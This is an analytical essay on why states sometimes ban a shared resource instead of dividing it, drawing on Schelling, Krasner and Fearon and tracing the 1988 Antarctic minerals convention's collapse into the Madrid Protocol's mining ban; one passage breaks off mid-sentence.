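# Why Negotiators Sometimes Ban the Use of a Resource Instead of Sharing It

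## Bans, moratoria and shares: the choice and three explanations for it

When several states want to use a resource that none of them owns, they can agree on rules for dividing it. Fishing states set catch quotas, and governments divide up the radio spectrum so that their stations do not interfere with each other. Sometimes, though, states ban the use altogether. They have banned, or tried to ban, mining in Antarctica and on the deep seabed, sealing and whaling, and nuclear weapons and tests, and some people now propose a ban on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Weapons and technologies are resources only in a loose sense, but they raise the same problem, because each state gains from its own use, suffers from the others' use, and needs their agreement on the rules.

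A ban is a puzzling choice for negotiators who judge outcomes by what they gain. Suppose that mining a region would earn more than the damage it would do. Sharing the region would then produce a surplus that a ban gives up, and in principle some division of that surplus would leave every party better off, if necessary with payments from the states that mine to the states that do not. Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient when another outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off, so a ban on a worthwhile activity is Pareto-inefficient. If negotiators choose a ban anyway, either the activity is worth little once they count the harm, or sharing has costs that use up the surplus, or something stops the parties from reaching a division they would all prefer.

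### Where one kind of agreement turns into another

A prohibition, or ban, forbids an activity to every party, with no fixed end date. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until the parties meet a stated condition, such as agreeing on rules or learning more about the harm. Managed sharing permits the activity and sets who may use how much of the resource, where and on what terms.

Real agreements fall between these definitions. A treaty that allows mining only with a permit that every member must approve is, on paper, managed sharing. But if it has twenty members, and each has a 90 percent chance of approving a given application, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty approve is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A company deciding whether to pay for exploration would be right to treat such a treaty as close to a ban. A moratorium can also become close to a ban if its condition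 is vague and any one party can deny that the others have met it. A ban that a majority may lift after some years is close to a moratorium, and a quota system becomes a halt in any year when the members set the quota at zero.

Parties can also forbid an activity in one place or by one method and divide up the rest, so the same treaty may be a ban for one user and a sharing arrangement for another. The most useful test of a borderline case is probably what happens the next year if the parties disagree. Use continues within the existing limits under managed sharing, but remains prohibited under a ban, a moratorium or a permit that needs everyone's consent.

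### A ban as the obvious place to stop

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) builds a theory of bargaining on focal points, which are outcomes that parties converge on because they stand out to all of them. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store and cannot communicate will each go where they think the other will expect them to go. Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk. In most negotiations there is a range of deals that both sides would rather accept than walk away, so whatever deal is proposed, one side or the other knows it could have held out for a better one. Both sides need some reason to stop holding out. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60 percent to demanding 50 can hold firm there, but if the negotiator retreats to 49, the other side will expect further concessions.

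Schelling's best-known example of a ban is poison gas. The European belligerents of the Second World War did not use it against each other in battle, and the understanding between them was largely tacit. They could have settled on another rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the side on the defensive, only in shells, or only after a warning. Schelling granted that several of these rules made sense and that many might have been more impartial between the two sides. But each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess on the first try might have ruined the chance of any limit. A complete ban avoided the questions of how much gas to allow, where and when. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the weapon, which gave both sides a text to follow if they chose, and the threat of retaliation in kind enforced the ban.

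In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" The earlier book has a test readers can try. Everyone proposes a limit on the use of nuclear weapons in writing, without consulting the others, and all win a prize if the answers match. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others and that the rest would have few or no matches. This was a thought experiment, and he reported no results.

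An outcome can be focal without being good. Schelling wrote that the only rule on which expectations can converge may discriminate against one side or inflict an unnecessary nuisance on both. Two parties could therefore end up with a ban, even though both would prefer some version of sharing, because they cannot settle on the same version.

Shares can stand out as well as zero, which makes it harder to explain bans by the prominence of zero alone. Schelling's own examples of focal points in open bargaining are mostly ways of sharing, such as equal shares, shares in proportion to population or national product, or whatever the parties agreed last time. When governments funded relief after the Second World War, they considered a great variety of formulas and settled on 1 percent of gross national product. An informal experiment of Schelling's suggests that people choose a proportional rule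 when they have one relevant number to base it on, but fall back on a cruder rule when they have several. Respondents, each answering alone, had to divide a $25 tax between two people with incomes of $150 and $100, and twelve of sixteen chose $15 and $10, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most chose an even split.

If negotiators settle on outcomes that stand out, a ban should be more likely where several yardsticks for shares compete (history, population, investment, distance) and none is the obvious choice, and sharing more likely where one yardstick dominates. Bans should also be total, because "almost none" stands out no more than "some". The effect should weaken when negotiators have years to talk and lawyers to help. Schelling conceded that negotiators with ample time could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, though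 open talks offer too many places to compromise. The explanation's main weakness is that an analyst can usually find something focal about whatever the parties chose, so it is useful only when someone can say beforehand which outcomes stand out.

### A ban as a way around the quarrel over shares

Distributive conflict is disagreement over who gets how much from an agreement that all sides prefer to no agreement. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that it had shaped how states dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and the observation of the Earth from space. Much of the scholarship on international institutions at the time dealt with cheating and missing information, but Krasner argued that the states in these cases disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The frontier is the set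 of deals in which no state can gain more without another losing, and each state preferred the deals that favored it. Relative power mostly decided the outcome. Where power was lopsided and states shared no basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, the stronger states did as they pleased and no common rules emerged. Where no state could settle the question alone, as with the spectrum, states made rules and fought over them again when new technology shifted the balance of power.

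Nothing in Krasner's cases points to a ban. The quarrel over shares ends there in the strong party's terms or in no rules. To get from the quarrel to a ban, one has to add the cost of the quarrelling itself, and for that the natural source is Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Fearon argued that almost every attempt at cooperation has two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then have to enforce it against the temptation to cheat. In the model, two states can choose between two workable deals. One state prefers deal x, the other prefers deal y, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they do not settle at once, the expected wait is

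(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the two deals are worth each year to the state that prefers x, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses each year without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In a case that Fearon worked through, the gap x − y is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The expected wait is then one year. Shrink the gap to 0.2 and it falls to a little over two months.

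A ban gives every party a share of zero, which removes the gap in shares but gives up the surplus that sharing would have produced. That looks like a bad trade if the quarrel over shares would be short and a better one if it would be long. In Fearon's model, quarrels last longer when the parties care more about the future. Halving the discount rate to 5 percent, for example, doubles the expected wait to two years. The longer a division will last, the more each party gains by holding out for a good share. A moratorium reduces this problem somewhat, because parties who expect a deal to bind them only for a while lose less by conceding, and in Fearon's model they settle sooner.

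Fearon noted that negotiators seldom have only two options. In standard models, negotiators who can propose any split and know each other's position agree immediately. They may delay if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way to show strength.

The objection I would press hardest against this explanation, if the first person were allowed here, is

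## The 1988 Antarctic minerals convention and how it would have shared mining

In June 1988, after six years of talks, 33 states finished a treaty that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under joint control. It never entered into force, and in 1991 the states that run Antarctic affairs agreed to ban mining instead. The case is a good test of why negotiators choose bans because the 1988 treaty records what sharing would have offered each state.

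### Seven claims and a treaty that set them aside

Seven states claim territory in Antarctica: Britain (since 1908), New Zealand (1923), France (1924), Australia (1933), Norway (1939), Chile (1940) and Argentina (1943). Every claim except Norway's is a wedge that narrows to the South Pole. The British, Chilean and Argentine wedges overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the most hospitable part of the continent, and no state claims one sector in the west. Australia, Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway recognize each other's claims, but the states without claims recognize none. Two of the states without claims, the United States and the Soviet Union, held that their explorers had given them grounds for a claim and reserved the right to make one.

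Twelve states, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Under Article IV, a state does not give up any claim, or basis for a claim, by joining, and nothing done in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Australia could therefore regard a Soviet research station in the sector it claimed as standing on Australian soil, while the Soviet Union could regard the land as belonging to no one, and neither had to persuade the other. The Consultative Parties, which are the original twelve and the states that later showed a serious research effort, make decisions under the treaty by consensus. There were 22 by 1989.

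This works for science because two countries can study the same ice without either needing to own it. But a mining company that spends billions on a deposit wants an exclusive right to it, and somebody has to have the authority to grant that right.

### Why a find would have reopened the dispute

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty has no rules on minerals. The issue had arisen by 1969, when companies made at least three inquiries to governments about prospecting, according to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, the second chapter of *Polar Prospects* (1989). The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that report at the request of congressional committees when the US Senate had to consider the minerals convention.

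A government could not answer a request for a permit to prospect or mine in Antarctica without taking a side on territorial claims. If a claimant state issued a permit under its own mining law, it would be acting as the owner, and the states that recognize no claims would object. If the United States issued a permit for the same place, it would be acting as if the claimant had no rights there. Oil prices jumped in 1973, and in early 1975 Texas Geophysical Instruments asked the US State Department for a permit to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas, but did not get one.

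A discovery would have been worse than a permit, because a claimant with oil in its sector might decide that exclusive ownership mattered more than good relations with the other parties. The danger was greatest on the Peninsula, where three claims overlap and where two of the claimants, Britain and Argentina, had fought a war over the nearby Falkland Islands in 1982. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most of the negotiating states believed a major find without agreed rules could start a "gold rush" and unravel the whole treaty system.

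The Consultative Parties agreed informally in 1976 to hold off on mineral activity. In London in 1977 they adopted a recommendation that urged restraint on exploration and exploitation while they made progress toward agreed rules. This moratorium was fragile because it was voluntary and depended on progress in the talks, and a rich discovery might have led governments to feel that it no longer bound them.

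In 1981 the parties decided to negotiate "as a matter of urgency". One reason was pressure from some developing countries, which wanted the United Nations to treat Antarctica, like the deep seabed, as the common heritage of mankind. The other was that the parties expected agreement to be easier before anyone found minerals. We would expect this from Fearon's account of bargaining. While nobody knows which sector is rich in minerals, no state can tell which division of the proceeds would favor it, so holding out for a better share gains little.

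### One oil project, from survey to production

The result was the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), known as CRAMRA or the minerals convention. A project that the Office of Technology Assessment invented for an appendix to its report, *Development of an Antarctic Oil Field*, shows how it would have worked. In it, four American oil companies form a consortium to look for oil under the Ross Sea, off the sector that New Zealand claims. They need a sponsor, meaning a member state with a "substantial and genuine link" to them, and choose the United States.

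Prospecting comes first and needs no permission. The United States notifies the Commission, the convention's main decision-making body, at least nine months in advance and describes the survey's location, methods and likely environmental effects. The companies then run 5,600 nautical miles of seismic survey lines. They may normally drill no deeper than 25 meters, and they gain no right to anything they find. A Commission member with doubts about the survey can demand an explanation and, if unsatisfied, ask for a meeting. But the Commission could stop or restrict the work only by passing a rule that applied to every prospector, which would take a three-quarters majority.

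The convention would have let prospecting companies keep commercially valuable data confidential. Their sponsoring state would have had to release the basic data within ten years, unless it certified that the data still had commercial value. Under the 1959 treaty, scientists exchange their results freely, so states had a reason to care whether an expedition counted as prospecting or research. The Office of Technology Assessment worried about prospecting "thinly veiled as research". A ban on mining would not remove that problem, because geologists would keep working in Antarctica.

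The survey looks promising, so the United States asks the Commission to open an area of the Ross Sea for oil. An advisory committee of experts assesses the environmental risks, and all the member states meet to give their view. The Commission must then decide by consensus, which the convention defines as the absence of a formal objection. The chair must try to reconcile an objector with the other members but cannot overrule the objection. Each decision covers one area and specific minerals, so a company that wanted copper from the same place would need a new consensus.

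Under Article 41, all the members would have had to agree that opening the area was consistent with the convention. A member was not supposed to object simply because it disliked mining, but it would have had plenty of other grounds to cite. No activity could go ahead until the members judged that it would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate, that the technology to operate safely existed, and that there was the capacity to respond effectively to an accident. A disappointed applicant could not expect much from the convention's arbitrators, who had no power to substitute their own discretion for the Commission's.

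If nobody objected, the Commission would have set up a Regulatory Committee of ten states to manage the area. Four would have been claimants, including any state that claimed that area, and six would have been non-claimants, always including the United States and the Soviet Union. At least three of the ten had to be developing countries. In the Ross Sea, New Zealand would have had a seat and nominated the other three claimants.

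The committee divides the area into blocks, invites applications and draws up a contract for each project it is willing to accept. This contract, the Management Scheme, covers matters such as safety, duration, insurance, inspection and payments. Approval requires two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the others. If all ten members vote, a project needs at least three of the four claimants and four of the other six, so two claimants or three of the others could block it. New Zealand could not block it alone.

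Approval gives the consortium the exclusive right to explore its blocks and a strong position if it finds oil. In the hypothetical project, the fifth exploratory well finds an oil field, and the United States applies for a development permit. The committee considers whether the plans have changed and would do unforeseen harm. If it sees no need to change the contract, it must issue the permit. It cannot revise the financial terms without the sponsor's consent unless the contract allows this. Readers of the text disagreed about what would happen if members wanted changes but no change had majority support. On one reading, development would go ahead.

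A single state could have been sure of blocking mining only when the Commission decided whether to open an area, before anyone had drilled a deep well. Its power would have been much weaker when the committee voted on the contract, and weaker still at the production stage. The committee would still have had a duty to suspend work that did more environmental damage than it had accepted, but it would have needed a two-thirds vote to find that this had happened.

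### Liability and inspection

An operator would be strictly liable for environmental damage, even if it had not been careless. Its liability would include the cost of cleaning up and, if nobody restored the site, compensation. It would be exempt only if the damage was caused by an exceptional natural disaster that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or by armed conflict or terrorism that no reasonable precaution could have stopped. If the damage happened because the sponsoring state had neglected its duties, that state would owe whatever the operator failed to pay.

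The negotiators left any limits on liability, the means of deciding claims and a fund for cleanups to a separate protocol, which the Commission would have to adopt by consensus. A state could not apply for an exploration or development permit until that protocol was in force for it. One reluctant member could therefore have stopped all mining for years by refusing to agree on the liability rules, without objecting to any area.

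The convention's inspection rules were stricter than those in most treaties. Any Commission member could send its own nationals to any mining installation at any time, and observers could fly over the whole region. Exploration could not start in an area until there was effective provision for inspecting it. These rules weaken the idea that negotiators choose bans because they are easier to check, at least in Antarctica. Inspectors would have had more to do under the convention than under a ban, since they would have had to check drilling practice and waste disposal as well as look for rigs. But the states had accepted inspection of their stations since 1961, and the convention protected only commercial secrets.

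### Who would have received the money

The convention went into detail about who decides and said very little about who gets what.

| Question | What the 1988 text settled | What it left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the minerals? | Mining neither strengthens nor weakens any claim | Ownership itself |
| Who may apply for a permit? | Any member state, for a company it sponsors, without discrimination | What non-discrimination means in detail (Commission, by consensus) |
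| How many blocks may one state hold? | A committee may set a limit | The limit |
| Who gets a block that several companies want? | The applicants try to settle it themselves; if they fail, priority goes to the bid with the broadest participation, especially by developing countries | The rest of the method (each Regulatory Committee) |
| What do operators pay? | Fees to cover the handling of applications; levies mainly to cover the cost of the institutions | The rates (Commission, by consensus); anything like a tax or royalty (each Management Scheme) |
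| Who gets any surplus? | The Commission must promote Antarctic research and respect the interests of the committee members most directly concerned | The split (Commission, by consensus) |

The largest sums would probably have come from taxes and royalties, which the convention describes as payments "in the nature of and similar to taxes, royalties or payments in kind". This wording presumably avoids calling them taxes outright because a state that levies a tax is acting as a sovereign. The convention does not specify how much operators would pay or who would receive the money. It provides only that some of it might go to the convention's institutions, so a claimant could argue that the rest should go to the state whose sector the oil came from. Under a separate clause, the budget rules do not prejudice any committee member's position on these payments.

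Postponing the question of shares helped the negotiators finish, but it also moved the dispute to when the Consultative Parties themselves expected agreement to be hardest, after someone had found minerals worth mining. A state that did not want to mine would have been in no hurry to settle. In Fearon's model, the expected wait for a deal gets longer as states lose less each year without one. In the earlier example, each state loses 5 a year without agreement and the expected wait is one year. If each state loses only 0.5 a year and nothing else changes, the expected wait is ten years. The model has only two states and the numbers are invented, but small losses from delay are realistic for a continent without a working mine.

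### What there was to share

In 1989 nobody knew of a mineral deposit in Antarctica worth mining. Ice covers about 98 percent of the land. Geologists had found traces of many minerals but large accumulations only of coal and iron ore, which are too plentiful elsewhere to be worth shipping from Antarctica. Waller's *Death of a Treaty* (1989) cited a study that put the oil under the western continental shelf at up to 45 billion barrels and the natural gas at up to 115 trillion cubic feet, but noted that experts disputed such hopes. The Office of Technology Assessment said past estimates of Antarctic oil were based on virtually no data. It reported that a general survey of the continent's minerals could take ten years and cost about $250 million.

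In the Ross Sea scenario, the analysts assumed a field of 4 billion barrels under 2,500 feet of water, with six floating platforms pumping up to 700,000 barrels a day into icebreaking tankers. At a 10 percent discount rate, the field would be profitable only if oil prices roughly doubled from their 1988 level. Fields of 1 billion or 250 million barrels would need prices three to eight times as high. The analysts called their assumptions optimistic, and they left out most of the cost of the geological work that comes before a discovery. But they also charged one field with the full cost of pipelines and tankers that several fields might share. They expected no oil for three decades, if ever.

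Metals looked little better. A mine would need ore worth $200 to $400 a ton in the ground, in a place that ships could reach. Gold on the Peninsula was the best prospect, because a gold mine produces little to ship.

Delay matters as much as cost. At the 10 percent rate that the analysts used, a dollar of profit thirty years away is worth less than six cents today. A government that renounced Antarctic mining in 1989 gave up a small chance of a distant profit, most of which might have gone to someone else. That makes a ban much less wasteful than it would be for a proven oil province. But some governments still valued the option to mine. The United States counted preserving its industry's chance to develop Antarctic resources, if that became feasible, among its four main interests in the continent.

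### Who could stop the convention, and who could stop a mine

To enter into force, the convention needed ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that took part in the final session, including 11 developed and 5 developing countries. Article 62 also required that the 16 include every state needed to set up the convention's institutions for all areas of Antarctica. It named no countries, but the committee for a claimed area had to include its claimant, and every committee had to include the United States and the Soviet Union. Any of the seven claimants or the two superpowers could therefore block the treaty by not ratifying it. Up to four of the other eleven parties could stay out without stopping it, provided that enough developing countries joined.

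The convention could not take effect without the consent of every state that claimed Antarctic territory. Without this rule, other governments could have licensed mines on land that Australia, for example, considers its own, causing the kind of dispute that Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty exists to prevent. But the rule also let any claimant block the agreement for reasons unrelated to its claim, as Australia and France did in 1989. The convention allowed no reservations, and no amendments for its first ten years, so a government that disliked one provision had to accept or reject the whole text.

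The convention was written as an agreement to share Antarctica's minerals, but an area stayed closed unless the members agreed to open it. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the convention "effectively bans mineral resource activities absent a consensus decision". A government that wanted no mining in Antarctica could have ratified it, joined the Commission and objected to every request. If it blocked the convention instead, only the voluntary restraint of 1977 would remain.

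A veto is less secure than a ban. A government has to use it every time, perhaps against allies with a promising survey, and a later government may choose not to. Environmental groups also argued that having mining rules at all would encourage companies by removing the legal uncertainty that kept investors away. Opponents of mining therefore had good reasons to want a ban. It is harder to see why states that wanted access would agree to one, although they had less to lose than it seemed, since a single objection could have denied them access anyway. In September 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a ban had no chance unless all of those states changed their policies.

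## How the minerals convention collapsed and a mining ban replaced it

All of those states changed their policies over about two years. On 4 October 1991 the Consultative Parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which forbids mining in Antarctica and sets no end date. It is usually called the Madrid Protocol, after the city where the parties adopted it. The reversal began with Australia and France, two claimant states that had joined the consensus behind the 1988 convention and then declined to sign it.

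### The Australian treasurer's objection

Australian ministers were arguing about the convention within days of its adoption in June 1988, and by mid-November they had exchanged 22 letters about it. Gareth Evans, who became foreign minister in September, and Graham Richardson, the environment minister, favored signing, but Paul Keating, the treasurer, opposed it. The University of Tasmania's archive catalogue, *National Antarctic documents*, lists a letter in which Keating urged the government to reopen the negotiations. In November, *Convention opposed* (1988), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that Keating had said Australia should not sign.

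If Keating, Australia's treasurer, rejected the sharing agreement because it gave Australia too little and then backed a ban, that would be good evidence that bans come out of disputes over shares. Some of the record supports this account. In March 1988, during the talks, officials briefed the environment minister on the Treasury's objections, which concerned only revenue and the rules on subsidies, not a loss of sovereign rights. Keating's wish to reopen the talks is also more consistent with a demand for better terms than with opposition to mining as such. But complaints about revenue and sovereignty are hard to separate. Australia claims about 42 percent of Antarctica, and it could expect more of the revenue than a state without a claim only if the other states gave that claim some weight.

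Keating's request had changed by 27 April 1989, when he wrote to the prime minister, Bob Hawke, to support the campaigners' plan to close Antarctica to mining (*Letter of the Treasurer in support of Antarctica being declared a world park*, 1989). The Treasury's complaint in 1988 was about money, but that does not show whether money was still Keating's reason a year later, or whether it influenced anyone else in the cabinet. *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (Blay and Tsamenyi, 1990) considers both environmental and economic reasons for Australia's reversal.

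### Two oil spills and two prime ministers

On 28 January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the Bahia Paraiso, ran aground near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel. On 24 March the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Neither accident involved Antarctic mining, but they made it harder to believe that anyone could clean up an oil spill in cold, remote water. A government could still have responded by joining the convention and voting against every mining application.

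On 20 April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, publicly objected to the convention as it stood, and newspapers reported that France wanted new negotiations. The underwater filmmaker Jacques Cousteau had been campaigning against the convention in France, and Rocard agreed emphatically when Cousteau said that industrial development should be banned outright. *Who can resist this guy?* (Shortis, 2015) credits Cousteau with a pivotal role in the convention's defeat. Rocard may also have had a reputation to repair, because environmental groups had attacked the airstrip France was building at its Antarctic station. Even so, France had not firmly decided against signing by the middle of the year.

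Rocard's objection meant that Australia would not be alone. Australia's opposition leader came out against Antarctic mining at the end of April, the Senate called on the government on 3 May not to sign, and five Green candidates won seats in the Tasmanian state election on 13 May. On 22 May the cabinet decided not to sign and to seek a ban instead. Hawke later called the idea that the refusal was an electoral tactic a "fantasy", and the policy outlasted the March 1990 election. But signing would have been the riskier choice at home because the opposition was already against mining.

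### Why Australia did not join and vote no

Australia could in principle have joined the convention and objected to every request to open an area. Hawke (1989), in *Transcript of joint news conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC*, explained that it did not do so because the government wanted to say openly that it opposed all mining, and its advisers had told it that it could not sign with a reservation to that effect. Evans added that, to make its position clear, Australia would have had to declare that it would use its veto to stop mining, which he thought was so much at odds with the idea behind the convention that "we wouldn't get away with it".

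This was a stronger reason not to make the declaration than not to sign, because Australia could have signed without it and then objected to each application on environmental grounds. Evans admitted some difficulty with the logic. But objecting case by case could not have committed later Australian governments or shown voters that the government had ruled mining out.

Both men conceded that the convention had merits. Hawke said it could offer something better than the existing situation, and Evans called it "better than no protective regime at all". Richardson said it had been a "pretty marginal decision" and that he had favored signing. Hawke and Evans refused to sign because they thought they could now get more. Hawke pointed to the Alaskan spill and to a March environmental conference in The Hague, which he said the governments there would not have attended a year earlier. When a reporter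 asked what would happen if Australia ended up with no convention and the existing restraint on mining collapsed, Hawke answered that every strategy has risks and that there was time to persuade the others.

The Australian government, then, preferred a ban to the convention, and the convention to no rules. Suppose the other governments ranked the convention first, a ban second and no rules last. Australia could then get a ban by blocking the convention, if it had the power to do so and was willing to risk ending up with no rules. As a claimant state, it had the power. The argument over the following year was largely about the size of the risk.

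### The defenders' case

The refusal shocked the other members of the Antarctic Treaty, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016). They worried mainly that the voluntary restraint of 1977 would break down. On 24 May, two days after Hawke's announcement, the United States warned that it would no longer feel bound by the restraint if the convention failed. The British government made the same argument in the House of Lords on 8 June. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the government did not expect any state to start mining soon, but said that a mineral shortage caused by political trouble elsewhere could change national interests. It said "unregulated activity" would follow, with consequences for the environment and the peace of the region.

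The defenders also thought that a ban could not last. In a confidential brief on Hawke's policy in October 1989, the British Foreign Office's South Pacific Department (1989) wrote that pressure on the world's resources was steadily increasing, and that Britain wanted to show how states could manage that pressure in Antarctica rather than, "like Canute", deny it any expression there. The officials did not believe that the parties would ever agree to an outright ban. They also worried about the split, because the treaty system works by consensus and the dispute had set Australia and France against the majority who had signed the convention.

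Evans answered both arguments in an August 1990 speech, *Protecting Antarctica* (Evans, 1990). He pointed out that nearly all the convention's supporters already accepted that there should be no mining for at least several decades, because nobody could do it safely. If mining was so unlikely for so long, he asked, why not accept a ban? He responded to the charge that states would overturn or ignore a ban by noting that the Antarctic Treaty had banned military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent since 1961 and that nobody called those bans unstable. He also thought the convention would bring mining closer, since it permitted prospecting at once, offered companies secure rights and let them keep their results confidential.

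The comparison with military activity is useful but does not settle much. The military ban has been easy to keep partly because few states want a base in Antarctica, and shortages elsewhere are unlikely to make one more attractive. Oil and metals, however, could become much more valuable, as the British government argued. The argument that a ban would give up little for several decades is stronger, although a defender of the convention could reply that a ban was not yet needed if nobody was going to mine for decades.

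The American warning was also weaker than it seemed, because a state that declares itself free to mine puts little pressure on the others if no company wants to mine. In January 1991 the British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told the House of Commons that the government knew of no company anywhere in the world that intended to explore for minerals or hydrocarbons in Antarctica (Hansard, 1991). Hawke had therefore been right that there was time. The restraint that the defenders had thought was at risk held until the ban took legal effect in 1998.

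### How the supporters of the convention came round

Hawke met Rocard in Paris in June 1989, then tried and failed to win over Britain and the United States. The Bush administration turned down the plan. According to Hansard (1989), a British minister said in July that Britain had told Hawke it still intended to ratify the convention and would consider further environmental measures, but "not at the expense of the convention". Parliament passed an act that month to put the convention into British law.

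Australia and France made the proposal a joint one in August. Two months later the Consultative Parties agreed to hold a special meeting on environmental protection in 1990, which did not require any of them to give up its position on mining. By November Hawke claimed, in a speech in Hobart, to have strong support from Belgium, Italy, West Germany and India. In a 1990 speech preserved in the PM Transcripts, he said that Australia had faced "almost total opposition" from the other states in the treaty system when it made its decision.

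Britain kept defending the convention for another year. According to Hansard (1990), a minister told the Commons in June 1990 that 19 of the 33 negotiating countries had signed it and that it would give the continent unparalleled protection. By January 1991 the government had given up on it. Without calling the earlier policy wrong, Garel-Jones said that the convention was unlikely to be ratified because two claimants had declined, and that Britain now wanted a compromise covering both minerals and the more immediate environmental threats.

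In July 1990 the United States called for a protocol on environmental protection, but not a permanent ban on mining. In November President Bush signed a law that forbade Americans to mine in Antarctica while the parties worked on a new agreement. Evans had reported in August that many governments were considering a moratorium of 30 years or longer, which he called a step toward the permanent ban that Australia preferred. He said that a year earlier it had been "almost unimaginable" that the parties would accept a long-term ban.

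The special meeting opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, in November 1990 and moved to Madrid in April 1991. Japan, which had also wanted to keep the option of mining, dropped its opposition to a ban that spring. The delegates then settled on a draft that banned mining and allowed the parties to lift the ban after 50 years, but only if every state that was then a Consultative Party agreed.

In June 1991 the United States objected to this last condition, which would have let any one of 26 states keep the ban in place forever. The American government wanted a way out for later generations that might disagree. The other parties and environmental groups pressed Washington to give way. The negotiators kept the requirement that all 26 agree and added a right to withdraw if an agreed change failed to take effect. President Bush announced on 3 July that the United States would sign, and the parties adopted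 the protocol in October.

### What the protocol forbids and how states could lift the ban

Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol reads in full, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban covers prospecting as well as mining, on land and at sea south of 60 degrees south. The parties agreed separately that harvesting ice does not count as a mineral resource activity. The protocol allows no reservations, so no state could sign it and keep a right to mine.

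Every state that was a Consultative Party in October 1991 had to ratify the protocol before it could enter into force, so 26 states each had a veto. Far fewer could have blocked the 1988 convention on their own. None of the 26 used its veto, and the protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, after the last ratification in December 1997. Fifty years after it took effect, the ban becomes slightly easier to change.

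| Step | Who must agree | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ban before 14 January 2048 | Every Consultative Party | Binding rules on mining must be in force |
| Adopting a change at a review conference after that date | A majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 original Consultative Parties | The change must include binding rules on mining that protect every state's position on territorial claims |
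| Bringing that change into force | Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26 original ones | None |
| Withdrawing from the protocol | Nobody else | A change to the ban, adopted at a review conference, has not taken effect within three years; the state must then give two years' notice |

After January 2048, any Consultative Party may ask for a review conference, but none has to. Even if the parties hold one, at least 20 of the 26 original states would have to vote for a change to the ban, and all 26 would have to ratify it. Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must also ratify the change, but this adds no further requirement as long as there are no more than 34 of them, because 26 is at least three quarters of 34. There were 29 when historians of the treaty last paid much attention to this rule.

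The parties cannot delete Article 7 until they agree on how to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. That would mean negotiating something like the 1988 convention again, with its arguments over claims, committees and money. A state that wanted to mine would have to win both that negotiation and the vote on the ban.

The withdrawal clause is narrower than a normal exit clause because a state can use it only after a review conference has adopted a change to the ban. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, a dissatisfied state could give notice in 2051 and leave the protocol in 2053. The clause also weakens each state's veto over the change. If 25 of the 26 original states ratify new mining rules and one refuses, the others can leave and mine without any agreed rules, which may be worse for the state that refused than the rules it rejected. Britain and the United States gave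 Australia much the same warning in 1989.

The ban stays in force if nobody acts in 2048, though many people believe it expires that year. *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, a recent article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes it as a "fifty-year moratorium", and one polar foundation named itself after the year 2041 on the assumption that the ban would end 50 years after 1991. The Australian Antarctic Program, which runs Australia's government work on the continent, says the idea of a 50-year ban is a common misconception that comes from the review rules.

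In practice, the protocol's mining ban works as a prohibition rather than a moratorium, even though it would end if the parties agreed on mining rules. The 1977 restraint was a moratorium because the parties meant it to last only until they had such rules. The protocol commits nobody to negotiate them, and if the parties disagree in 2048, mining remains forbidden in 2049.

### Why the parties ended up with a ban

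Darby (1994) argues in *Non-state actors in the Antarctic treaty system* that environmental groups were the main force behind the convention's defeat. Darby writes that a closed and little-known group of negotiators had produced a convention that lacked legitimacy with the public, and that campaigners won over both the public and parts of several governments. This explains why politicians found it so easy to reject the convention. But campaigners had opposed the minerals talks for years and the parties still adopted the convention in June 1988, so something else must have changed between then and May 1989.

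Andrew Jackson, who according to a Wilson Center profile advised on Australian policy during the negotiation of the protocol, later concluded that no single factor explains the reversal. Jackson gives weight to the politicians and campaigners, the accidents at sea and the customary practices of the treaty system, and thinks that nobody could have predicted or arranged their combination. This is a reason for caution in drawing a general rule from the case. But Jackson's conclusion concerns the timing of the change, and it leaves open why the parties replaced the convention with a ban instead of a revised convention.

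A ban replaced the convention partly because any revised convention would also have needed Australia's consent, and Australia had publicly committed itself to no mining. That left a ban, a long moratorium, or the existing restraint, which might not have lasted. The convention's supporters gave up little by accepting a ban, because they had expected no mining for decades and the convention would probably have produced none. Negotiating the separate protocol on liability could have delayed exploration for years. The same group of states took until 2005 to agree on liability for ordinary environmental emergencies in Antarctica, such as spills from research stations and tourist ships, and that agreement is still not in force.

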